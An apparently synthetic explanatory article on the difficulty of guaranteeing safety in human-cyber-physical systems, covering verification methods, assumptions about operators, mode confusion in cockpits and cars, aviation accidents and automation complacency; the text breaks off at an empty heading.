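# Human-cyber-physical systems: why automation that assists pilots, surgeons and drivers is hard to guarantee safe

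## What a human-cyber-physical system is and what it means to guarantee one safe

A human-cyber-physical system (HCPS or h-CPS) is a physical process that software and a person control together, such as an airliner with its crew, a surgical robot with its surgeon, or a car with driver assistance. The term "cyber-physical system" covers any machine whose software senses the physical world and acts on it, such as a pacemaker or a factory robot. Engineers add "human" when a person also controls the machine. The operator is the person who shares control, such as the pilot, surgeon or driver. The automation is the software, together with its actuators, that senses, decides or acts on the operator's behalf.

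A human-cyber-physical system runs as a loop. Sensors measure the physical process, the automation computes a command from the measurements, actuators carry out the command, which changes the process, and the sensors measure it again. The operator is part of the same loop, sensing with eyes and ears and acting through a stick, console or steering wheel. *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017) adds a "mixed-initiative supervisor", which sits between the operator and the automatic controller and determines whose command reaches the machine.

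In a cockpit, the physical process is the motion of the aircraft. The autopilot reads altitude and heading and moves the control surfaces to hold the values the crew has selected, and the crew can change those values or disconnect it. In robotic surgery, the process is the motion of instruments inside a patient. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console, software converts those movements into instrument movements, and the surgeon uses a camera image to decide what to do next. In a car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control, cameras and radar measure the lane and the vehicle ahead, software steers and sets the speed, and the driver watches and can steer or brake at any moment.

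Real settings often involve more people and machines. *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) describes an operating room with surgeons, anaesthesiologists, nurses and several devices, and a cockpit whose crew also coordinates with the tower. The architecture is based on the distinction between ground truth, the actual state of the surroundings, and each participant's belief about it. It requires the beliefs of both people and machines to come within a set margin of the truth after a bounded delay. Both can be wrong. For example, a radar can miss a stopped car, and a driver can believe that their own car is about to brake when it is not.

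SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for cars. It defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises it continuously. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under defined conditions and returns control when the driver needs to intervene. Levels 4 and 5 don't depend on a driver who is ready to step in. The levels describe the driver's intended role, which may differ from what the driver actually does. In SAE's terms, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver and is neglecting it, so a car's level is not evidence that its driver is paying attention. Automatic emergency braking falls outside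 the scheme because it intervenes only for a moment, and a car at any level may have it.

### Two research projects

In his project *Provably-safe Interventions for Human-Cyber-Physical Systems (HCPS)*, Sam Burden, an electrical engineer at the University of Washington, observes that planes now assist pilots, robots assist surgeons and cars assist drivers. Designers add this automation to guarantee safety and performance. Burden writes that such guarantees "are hard to provide" because people may misunderstand the automation's intentions or behave in ways nobody anticipated, and he cites the crash of Air France flight 447 as an example. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project from April 2016 to March 2018, according to its listing on CPS-VO, an online archive of research in the field.

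Burden narrowed the work to teleoperation, in which a person steers a remote robot. Burden argues in slides of the same title that any intervention by the automation alters the loop from the person's senses to their movements, so a safe intervention requires a validated predictive model of that loop. In the group's small experiment, subjects used a one-dimensional input device to make a cursor follow a moving reference, a much simpler task than flying an airliner. The researchers varied the reference and added disturbances, then estimated from the responses how much of each subject's control was feedback (correcting an error already on the screen) and how much was feedforward (a command issued in advance, based on how the subject expects the cursor to respond). A subject whose feedforward is close to the mathematical inverse of the machine's dynamics has learned how the machine responds,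 and is to that extent predictable.

The VeHICaL project (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems) began in September 2016. The NSF awarded $4.6 million over five years to a team from Berkeley, Caltech and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to the TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). Engineers had treated designing the controller and designing the operator's interface as separate jobs. The project aimed to design the two together, "with provable guarantees", according to CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018). The team wanted to prove properties of both the controller and the logic that switches or shares control between the controller and the operator. Its test cases were semi-autonomous cars and drones. The NSF has since funded another large project, *Cognitive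 Autonomy for Human CPS* (2019 to 2025), on systems that adapt to the person and still give high-confidence assurances of reliability.

### What a guarantee consists of

A safety guarantee is a claim that the system will reach no unsafe state if the assumptions hold. The designer has to write down beforehand which states count as unsafe, such as an instrument tip beyond a set boundary or a car in contact with the one ahead.

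In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish two meanings of "guarantee" that are often confused. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, and an engineer can prove it without using a real machine. An operational guarantee is a property of the real machine in its real surroundings. The machine has the property if the model has it and the assumptions linking the model to the machine and its surroundings are true. If an assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the machine.

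The human assumption is the part of a safety guarantee that states what the operator will do, and how fast. Engineers seldom write it out. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, and tagged them. Tags for modelling assumptions (how the system was simplified, and how far the simplification held) made up 53.8% of the total. Human behaviour was one of several tags that each made up less than 6%. Their sample excluded research on human interaction, so the figure probably understates how often specialists in that area state such assumptions, but it does suggest that a typical proof about a control system states no assumption about people.

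Engineers have three main ways of gathering support for a guarantee, and these differ in what they cover.

Formal verification proves that a model M satisfies a property P. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the usual refinement of adding a specification E of the environment, which makes the assumptions about it explicit. In a human-cyber-physical system, that specification has to include the operator. Model checking is the most automatic form of verification. A program searches every reachable state of a formal model for a violation of the property. For a car, a state might record the gap to the vehicle ahead, the speed, whether the automation is engaged and whether the driver is braking. The program starts from the initial state and follows every possible transition. It either finds that no reachable state violates the property or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step route to a state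 that does. The search covers only behavior included in the model, so it will miss the case of a driver falling asleep if the model leaves that possibility out.

Simulation runs a model forward from chosen starting conditions. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) contrasts this with proof, which covers every environment in the model, while a simulation tests the system in a given scenario or set of scenarios. Engineers often have to rely on simulation because cyber-physical systems are frequently too complex for formal verification and real-world testing during development can be too dangerous, as Corso, Moss and colleagues note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They use it to look for disturbances that make the system fail, find the most likely failure and estimate the probability of failure.

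In field testing, a real operator uses the real machine. It is the only one of the three methods that involves no model of the person, but it covers only the people and situations that occur during the test. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) shows how the methods fit together in an assembly cell that a worker shares with a robot arm. Engineers first use a model, in which randomly timed scripted gestures stand in for the worker, to verify that the arm never hits the worker. They then run the cell with a real person. If the results disagree, the error may be in the model of the worker, the interaction protocol or the numerical bounds.

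### A worked example: 2.5 seconds to brake

A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A stopped vehicle comes into view 150 m ahead, and the car can brake at 6 m/s². The unsafe state is contact between the two.

Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 900/12 = 75 m. That leaves 75 m, or 2.5 s at 30 m/s, for the driver to notice the vehicle, decide and press the pedal. Whether the car can be guaranteed safe therefore depends on what we assume about the driver.

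The most cautious choice is to assume nothing about the driver. The driver may then fail to brake, and the car hits the stopped vehicle at full speed, so safety cannot be guaranteed while braking is left to the driver. A guarantee may be possible if the car brakes by itself at 75 m and the driver cannot cancel the braking. Researchers who speak of safety under any behaviour usually restrict which behaviours count. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, study shared control, in which operator and automation act on the same process at the same time. They ask for automation that reaches no unsafe state "under any admissible human behaviour", and they use a model of the driver, derived from simulations of human cognition, to determine what is admissible. They state explicitly that the guarantee holds if the person behaves as the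 model predicts.

*A fixed response.* The designer may instead assume that the driver brakes fully within some time T. The car stops in time if 30T + 75 is less than 150, that is, if T is below 2.5 s. With T = 1.5 s it stops 30 m short of the stopped vehicle. This one-line proof covers only drivers who brake fully within 1.5 s. A driver who takes 3 s travels 90 m before braking, has 60 m left, and hits the stopped vehicle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). The safe response time also depends on the physical assumptions. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², braking takes 112.5 m and the limit on T falls from 2.5 s to 1.25 s, so a driver who responds in 1.5 s would stop in time on a dry road but crash on the wet one.

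Fixed assumptions can be more complex than a single number. Seshia and colleagues presented a planner for automated lane changes in 2017. Their slides list its simplifications, including that the human driver is rational and deterministic and has full access to the automated car's actions over a short horizon.

Reaction times vary, so a designer can model them with a probability distribution and guarantee that crashes are rare, provided the distribution is accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that reaction times follow a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right-hand tail, and have a median of 1.2 s. A driver then exceeds 2.5 s in about 0.7% of encounters if the spread parameter is 0.3, and in about 3.3% if it is 0.4. The two curves look similar near the median, where an experiment collects most of its data, but differ by a factor of more than four in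 the tail, where the crashes occur. If the driver is also looking at a phone in 2% of encounters and always brakes too late in those, the crash rate is at least 2%, however carefully someone has measured attentive drivers.

*VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a motion planner for robots near people that attaches a degree of confidence to the human model's probabilistic predictions instead of treating them as true. This makes a poor model less dangerous, but the planner still yields a probability of safety, and somebody has to decide whether that probability is high enough.

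### Why keep a person in the loop

Removing the operator might make a system easier to guarantee safe. According to Burden's abstract, some applications may eventually be fully automated, and cars can already drive themselves in traffic. But Burden expects people and automation to need to hand control to one another "for the foreseeable future" because of legal and ethical concerns over safety, accountability and non-repudiation (ensuring that whoever took an action cannot later deny it). Burden's slides add political concerns. Most of these concerns have little to do with whether an operator makes accidents less likely. For example, a hospital needs someone to answer for a death on the operating table even if the robot would have done as well alone.

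Feng gives a more practical reason in *Formal Methods for Human-Cyber-Physical Systems*, an NSF project at the University of Virginia that began in 2020: people and automation have complementary strengths. One of Feng's examples is the artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin and requires the patient to approve the dose for a meal. The patient knows what is in the meal, which a glucose sensor does not measure in advance. The design therefore depends on the approval, and any guarantee about the patient's blood sugar has to assume the approval comes in time.

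## Misunderstanding what the automation is doing

The braking example assumed that the driver knew they had to brake. A driver who doesn't realize that adaptive cruise control has switched off will wait for the car to slow down, possibly for the whole 2.5 seconds. Reaction times from drivers who know they have to brake don't cover this case.

The driver in this example is wrong about the car's mode, a setting that changes how the automation responds to the same input. Operators work from a mental model, their beliefs about what state the automation is in and what it will do next. Mode confusion is a safety-relevant mismatch between the mental model and the actual mode. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes it as a rich source of automation surprises, the wider class of events in which an automated system does not behave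 as its operator expects.

Operators can misunderstand what the automation is doing even when no component has failed. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) cites a Boeing count of 75 fatal accidents in the worldwide commercial jet fleet between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component failed and the aircraft's systems worked as designed. Mode confusion explains only some of these accidents, but proving that the equipment met its specification would not have ruled out most of them.

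### From a mode change to a wrong action

Mode confusion typically develops in four steps. The automation changes mode, the display shows the change weakly or not at all, the operator keeps the old mental model, and the operator's next action has an unintended effect. Rushby retells a clear case that NASA researcher Everett Palmer recorded while 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

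The aircraft was at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared the crew to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed "altitude capture", a function that makes the autopilot level off at the selected height instead of continuing to climb. At about 4,000 feet he switched the autopilot from holding a climb rate to holding an airspeed. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to its target altitude for the autopilot to enter a levelling-off mode by itself, which disarmed altitude capture. One window on the mode display changed from "ALT" to blank, and another showed the new mode.

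A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. Moments earlier, this would have changed only the rate of climb towards 5,000 feet. Now it took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, with capture no longer armed. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm", and he levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where another aircraft could have been. He was mistaken, because capture had armed and then disarmed. A different design of the mode logic could have saved this crew, but a brighter or better-placed indicator would not have, because nobody can read a display in a tenth of a second.

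### Design flaws that invite confusion

Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety at MIT, and her colleagues listed six such flaws. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, gives them as ambiguous interfaces, indirect mode changes, inconsistent behaviour, lack of appropriate feedback, unintended side effects and limits on the operator's authority.

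An ambiguous interface may have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew could set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window for both and a push-button to switch between them. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a case history by the US aviation regulator, the cockpit recording indicates that the crew intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft actually descended at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the rate that a 3.3-degree descent requires at an approach speed of 140 knots. The window would have shown "-33" for the vertical speed and "-3.3" for the angle. The investigators did not conclusively establish that the crew had selected the wrong mode, but they recommended that the display show an unambiguous value in the units in use and that the target also appear on the pilots'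 main flight display (reproduced in FAA, 2022).

Rodriguez and colleagues found an indirect mode change, one that the automation makes without a command from the operator, in a flight management system they had modelled on the MD-11's. They invented many of the details and warn that nothing in their example applies to the real aircraft. During an automatic descent, the system compares the airspeed with a limit that applies below a certain altitude. If the aircraft is still too fast 750 feet above that altitude, the system stops the descent and levels off. It resumes the descent once the speed is 3 knots below the limit. A message about the speed limit appears on a separate control unit and later disappears, but the mode display does not change. A pilot who misses the message sees the aircraft stop descending for no visible reason.

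The same system behaves inconsistently. If the aircraft is more than 5 knots too fast on its descent path, the message "ADD DRAG" appears and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. If it is more than 5 knots too slow, "REDUCE DRAG" appears, but the pilot doesn't have to do anything because the system adds thrust by itself once the shortfall reaches 10 knots. The messages look like matching instructions, so a pilot who learns that the system corrects a low speed by itself may wrongly expect it to correct a high speed too.

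Feary and Roth illustrate missing feedback with the Boeing 737 that crashed on approach to Amsterdam in February 2009. The captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. The crew knew this but did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was using its readings. The autothrottle reduced thrust too far for the approach, the aircraft stalled and the crew failed to recover it. The display used the same label for the autothrottle behaviour the crew would have expected at that stage of the approach and the one that was active. Boeing had advised crews in writing not to use the associated autothrottle for landing when a radar altimeter had failed, but it did not regard the failure as a safety hazard and added no training or alerts. In effect, Boeing assumed in its safety case that crews would know of this advice and act on it.

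On another autopilot that Rushby analysed, turning the altitude dial during a "change level" climb selects a new target altitude, but turning the vertical speed wheel has the side effect of changing the mode.

Engineers who know a system well can also lose track of its modes. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, asked how a representative flight guidance system could enter its default roll mode, which pilots never select directly. They listed 19 known ways and tried to prove that the list was complete, but the proofs failed and exposed two more. They remark that none of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, yet people familiar with the specification had been unable to list them all, and pilots who learn the system from a training manual are unlikely to do better.

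### A formal definition

Designers can use Leveson's list to decide where to look, but not to determine whether a given design can confuse a given operator. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) complained that researchers used the term "mode confusion" with "surprisingly different meanings" and proposed a mathematical definition. Their running example was a robotic wheelchair that its user and software drive together.

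They describe both the machine and the mental model by what each can do and what each can decline to do. A trace is a sequence of events, such as "user pushes joystick forward, wheelchair moves, wall comes within 70 cm". A failure, in this technical sense, is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the system may block once s has happened. Here, for example, X could contain "wheelchair moves forward". A system P refines a specification S if

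traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

P refines S when P never does anything that S rules out and never blocks anything that S requires to be possible. Bredereke and Lankenau treat the mental model as the specification and the machine, as the user perceives it, as the implementation. Mode confusion occurs if and only if the perceived machine does not refine the mental model. The second condition failed for the captain in Palmer's simulator, because his mental model required the aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet and the autopilot could no longer do so.

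Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode as a set of possible safety-relevant futures, which an observer can describe without knowing anything about the software's internal variables. Steering angles of 30 and 35 degrees, for example, are different states of a wheelchair, but they belong to the same mode if the difference doesn't affect obstacle avoidance.

Under this definition, users who know they can't predict what the machine will do are not confused, because their mental model allows several outcomes. That seems right for a single decision, but it also means that a pilot who thought the autopilot might do anything would never suffer mode confusion, even though that pilot could not use the autopilot to fly a planned route. The authors see a version of this problem in automatic mode changes. A user who allows for the change won't be surprised by it, but if no clear signal follows, the user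 has to keep track of a growing number of possibilities.

The definition also sorts mode confusions by cause. The user may fail to observe an event, may have false beliefs about how the machine works, or may know how it works but, under pressure, simplify that knowledge and leave out something relevant. A clearer signal helps with the first cause, and a better manual or simpler machine logic helps with the second. Bredereke and Lankenau leave much of the third to psychologists.

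Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson objected that avoiding mode confusion would not by itself prevent many crashes, because the underlying problem is a "knowledge gap" in which pilots don't perceive enough to keep track of the mode. Bredereke and Lankenau answer that this is a mode confusion caused by faulty observation. They are right as a matter of definition, but the practical objection still holds, because correcting the mode logic doesn't remove the danger if the pilot still can't follow it.

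### Finding the MD-88 surprise automatically

Autopilots suit this kind of analysis. Degani and Heymann (2000) write in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* that logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, and continuous equations make up the rest. An analyst can therefore describe much of an autopilot as a state machine, which lists the system's states and the events that move it from one to another. Rushby wrote one state machine for the autopilot in Palmer's case and another for a plausible mental model, then had a program run them side by side through every possible sequence of events.

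Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables. The pitch mode is one of vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold, and capture is either armed or not. He left out altitudes, speeds and climb rates, and represented the aircraft's movement by two events, "near the selected altitude" and "arrived". The pilot's mental model has one variable, whether the pilot believes the autopilot will stop the climb at the selected altitude. In the mental model, once armed, capture stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The pilot may know that a levelling-off mode exists but treats it as a detail of how capture works.

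The two machines agree if the pilot believes capture is on exactly when it is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off. Rushby stated this as a condition that must hold in every state, and the model checker, a program called Murφ, found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time:

| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Capture armed in the autopilot | Capture on in the mental model |
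|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears selected altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The third row still satisfies the condition because the aircraft is levelling off as the pilot expects. In the fourth row, nothing will stop the climb, but the pilot believes something will. This sequence surprised the captain in the simulator.

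Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by examining a formal specification by hand, and had proposed a repair that keeps capture armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude and enters altitude hold. Rushby made the change and ran the search again, which produced a new counterexample. If the pilot arms capture and then presses altitude hold to stay at the current altitude for a while, the repaired autopilot disarms capture, but capture is still armed in the mental model. Leveson and Palmer's own specification had the same problem, though they had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals.

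Rushby changed altitude hold so that it suspends capture instead of cancelling it, but the search then found a third counterexample. A pilot who presses the capture button a second time expects to cancel the level-off, but if the aircraft has already begun levelling off, the autopilot disarms capture and levels off anyway. Rushby then made the button do nothing during the levelling-off phase, and the search covered all seven reachable states without finding an error. This last repair changed the mental model as well as the machine, because the pilot now has to know that the button does nothing during that phase.

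Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief about capture. Murφ found many errors. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and a rule that the pilot checks the light before every action. With both in place, the pilot's belief was correct after every action. This result assumes that the pilot checks the light every time.

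The method's main weakness is that analysts can't inspect a pilot's mental model directly. They have to derive one from training material, interviews or observation, and different pilots hold different models. Rushby argues that a plausible model is enough because he is looking for bugs, not trying to prove their absence. This holds when the search finds a problem, because a design that violates what its training material leads pilots to expect deserves attention whoever is flying. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since it applies only to pilots who share the modelled beliefs. Rushby mentions a proposal by Denis Javaux and Peter Polson that people unconsciously drop the parts of a mental model they rarely use. If so, experienced pilots may have simpler models than the manual suggests, and the automation may surprise them in ways that a search based on the manual would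 miss.

The autopilot model needs checking too. Rushby says he has no idea whether his version matches the real DC-9 or MD-88. His approach also leaves out attention and memory, apart from the random flip. He later combined it with simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013), written with Gabriel Gelman and Karen Feigh. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), from Leveson's group, instead adapts a general hazard analysis method to look for unsafe actions an operator could take because of an inaccurate mental model.

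### How often operators are surprised

Automation has surprised many pilots, though nobody has a good figure for how often this happens per flight. Joshi and colleagues cite a 1999 survey of 1,268 pilots by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, in which 73% said they had accidentally selected a wrong mode at some time and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise. They also cite an MIT study that found 184 incidents involving mode awareness in NASA's database of voluntary safety reports. Neither source gives a rate, because the survey asked about whole careers and pilots report only some of the incidents they notice.

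Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). The pilots watched basic flight data such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often failed to verify the modes they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Given these results, it seems optimistic to assume that Rushby's forgetful pilot checks a light before every action, at least if the light is part of the ordinary mode display.

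Drivers have similar trouble with much simpler displays. In *Effects of Training and Display Content on Level 2 Driving Automation Interface Usability* (2020), Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and colleagues showed 80 people videos of a Mercedes with partial automation. Half first received a short explanation of the display. Most people in both groups could tell when the car had adjusted its speed, but most struggled to understand what was happening when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead, which is when a driver most needs to know. Watching a video is easier than driving, so the study probably doesn't exaggerate the problem, but it tested only one interface.

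### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, published its final report on the crash in 2012.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight control software switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law determines how the aircraft responds to the pilot's stick, so this was a change of mode. In normal law the software stops the wing from reaching the angle at which it stalls, even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, but alternate law lacks this protection.

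The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, which the software treats as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A crew that judged its actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

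According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall. The BEA's contributing factors include the difficulty of recognising what the switch to alternate law implied, and guidance symbols on the display that may have led the crew to think their actions were right. It also criticised the pilots' training in manual flying at high altitude. The accident fits Bredereke and Lankenau's definition if the pilot flying still assumed normal law, because the aircraft would then have done something his mental model ruled out. Whether he did is uncertain, because it can only be inferred from the recordings of what the pilots said and did.

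Some researchers have tried to make such inferences rigorous with epistemic logic, which has symbols for "the agent knows that" and "the agent believes that". An agent can believe something false but can only know what is true. Seth Ahrenbach's *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2017) adds safe actions to this logic and applies it to flight 447. It assumes that the pilot is minimally rational, meaning that he performs an action only if he believes it is safe. If he pulls back on the stick in a stall, which is unsafe, he must have falsely believed that doing so was safe. Ahrenbach then infers what safety-critical information the pilot was missing. He used a proof assistant to check each step. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) examines a related theory by Ahrenbach and Alwyn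 Goodloe and restates its axioms in a second proof tool.

The proof depends on the assumption that the pilot acts rationally. A startled pilot may pull back by reflex, without believing anything about whether it is safe, and the logic would then imply a false belief that he never had. The approach seems more useful to a designer, who can work out what information a pilot needs to avoid an unsafe action and check that the display provides it.

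### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. The crew survived and described what they had expected the automation to do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2014.

The aircraft was too high on a visual approach in clear weather. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft towards a preset altitude. The crew had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change, pulling the levers back manually put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it no longer controls speed.

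The pilot believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at its selected approach speed of 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103 knots. The crew recognised the problem at around 200 feet but did not begin to abort the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, along with a badly managed descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abort. The contributing factors it named include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. In Bredereke and Lankenau's terms, there were two causes. The pilot had a false belief about how the autothrottle worked, and the crew missed the hold mode and falling speed shown on the display, which could have corrected it. The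 false belief was easy to acquire because the autothrottle did maintain the speed in most circumstances.

### Explanations or new labels

Many accident reports describe such events as a "loss of situation awareness", meaning that the crew no longer understood what was going on around them, or as "complacency", meaning that they trusted the automation too much to check it. *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), by Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, argues against this practice because it replaces one large label with another instead of breaking the event down into measurable parts. If the evidence that a crew lost situation awareness is that it crashed, the loss can't also explain the crash. The claim also can't be refuted, because an investigator with hindsight can always find something the crew failed to notice.

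Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens cited a large body of experiments and replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure these states separately from performance. In one common technique, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and asks the operator where the other aircraft are or what the automation is doing. Operators can answer well and perform badly, or answer badly and perform well, so the technique measures something distinct from performance, and experiments can show that a prediction about it is wrong.

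The reply works for experiments but is weaker for accident reports, because nobody can pause a flight shortly before a crash to question the pilots. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* calls hidden states such as situation awareness and trust controversial and hard to define or measure, but considers them useful for building engineering models.

The same criticism applies to mode confusion if an investigator infers the crew's mental model from the crash and then uses it to explain the crash. Rushby avoided this by deriving the mental model from simple, plausible beliefs about what the controls do. The analysis of Asiana 214 partly avoids it too, because the pilot's account of what he expected is evidence separate from the falling airspeed. Air France 447 is harder because no such account exists. The BEA could establish that the aircraft's stall warning stops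 below 60 knots, but this is a fact about the aircraft that holds regardless of what the crew believes.

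## Watching the automation and taking over from it

An operator who knows exactly how the automation works can still miss its mistakes by not looking, or respond to them too late. In a car with partial automation, the driver has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over within seconds when it doesn't.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why it is hard for people to watch automation and take over from it. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty of watching the automation and stepping in when it fails. The operator also gets less practice at stepping in as the automation improves.

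Skills fade without use, so an operator who once controlled a process well but has since only watched it may be close to a beginner when they have to take over. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so an out-of-practice operator needs more skill than usual. The crew of Air France 447 were in this position when the autopilot disconnected.

Someone who controls a process by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of it, including what has just changed and what is about to change. Bainbridge notes that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. A driver who takes over from automation has only seconds to do the same.

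Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings steady until it can't compensate any further, and the operator then has to take over when the process is in its worst state. The operator can't check the automation's decisions one by one either. If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

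Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Airlines provide some of this training by regularly sending pilots back to the simulator, but hardly anyone retrains car drivers.

### Vigilance and complacency

Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her evidence was the work of Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force because radar operators were missing targets. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever it made an occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double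 jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, operators of automated systems usually have other work to do, and they can shift their attention to it from the automation. Experimenters measure the resulting complacency by counting how many of the automation's failures the operator misses. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported the classic experiment in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a simplified cockpit simulation, volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any fault the automation missed. For some volunteers, the automation corrected a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, the share switched between the two every ten minutes.

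Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. Volunteers watched the gauges well when that was their only task, so they could evidently see the faults but had stopped looking for them when they had three tasks to do.

In that experiment, people with consistently poor automation were about as inattentive as people with consistently good automation. But Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo tested more reliable automation in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (2007) and found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. Monitoring less is partly sensible, since checking a system that is almost never wrong takes attention away from tasks that need it.

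Making automation more reliable can improve safety less than expected, because operators then have less reason to watch it and may miss more of its failures. The rate of dangerous events depends on how often the automation fails multiplied by the share of failures the operator misses. Suppose a car needs its driver to take over once every 1,000 km and the driver misses 5% of those occasions, which makes one missed failure every 20,000 km. Engineers then make the automation ten times as reliable, but the driver watches less and misses 40%. There is now one missed failure every 25,000 km, so the tenfold improvement has removed only a fifth of them. A safety case that still assumed 5% would understate the risk by a factor of eight.

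Drivers on real roads also become less attentive over time. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, lent cars to 20 people for a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo with partial automation. By the end of the month, those ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the automation, such as handling a phone or letting go of the wheel. Ten drivers are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but the trend matters for short tests of new systems, because drivers will be at their most attentive during a test that lasts only an afternoon.

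### Two crashes in hands-free mode

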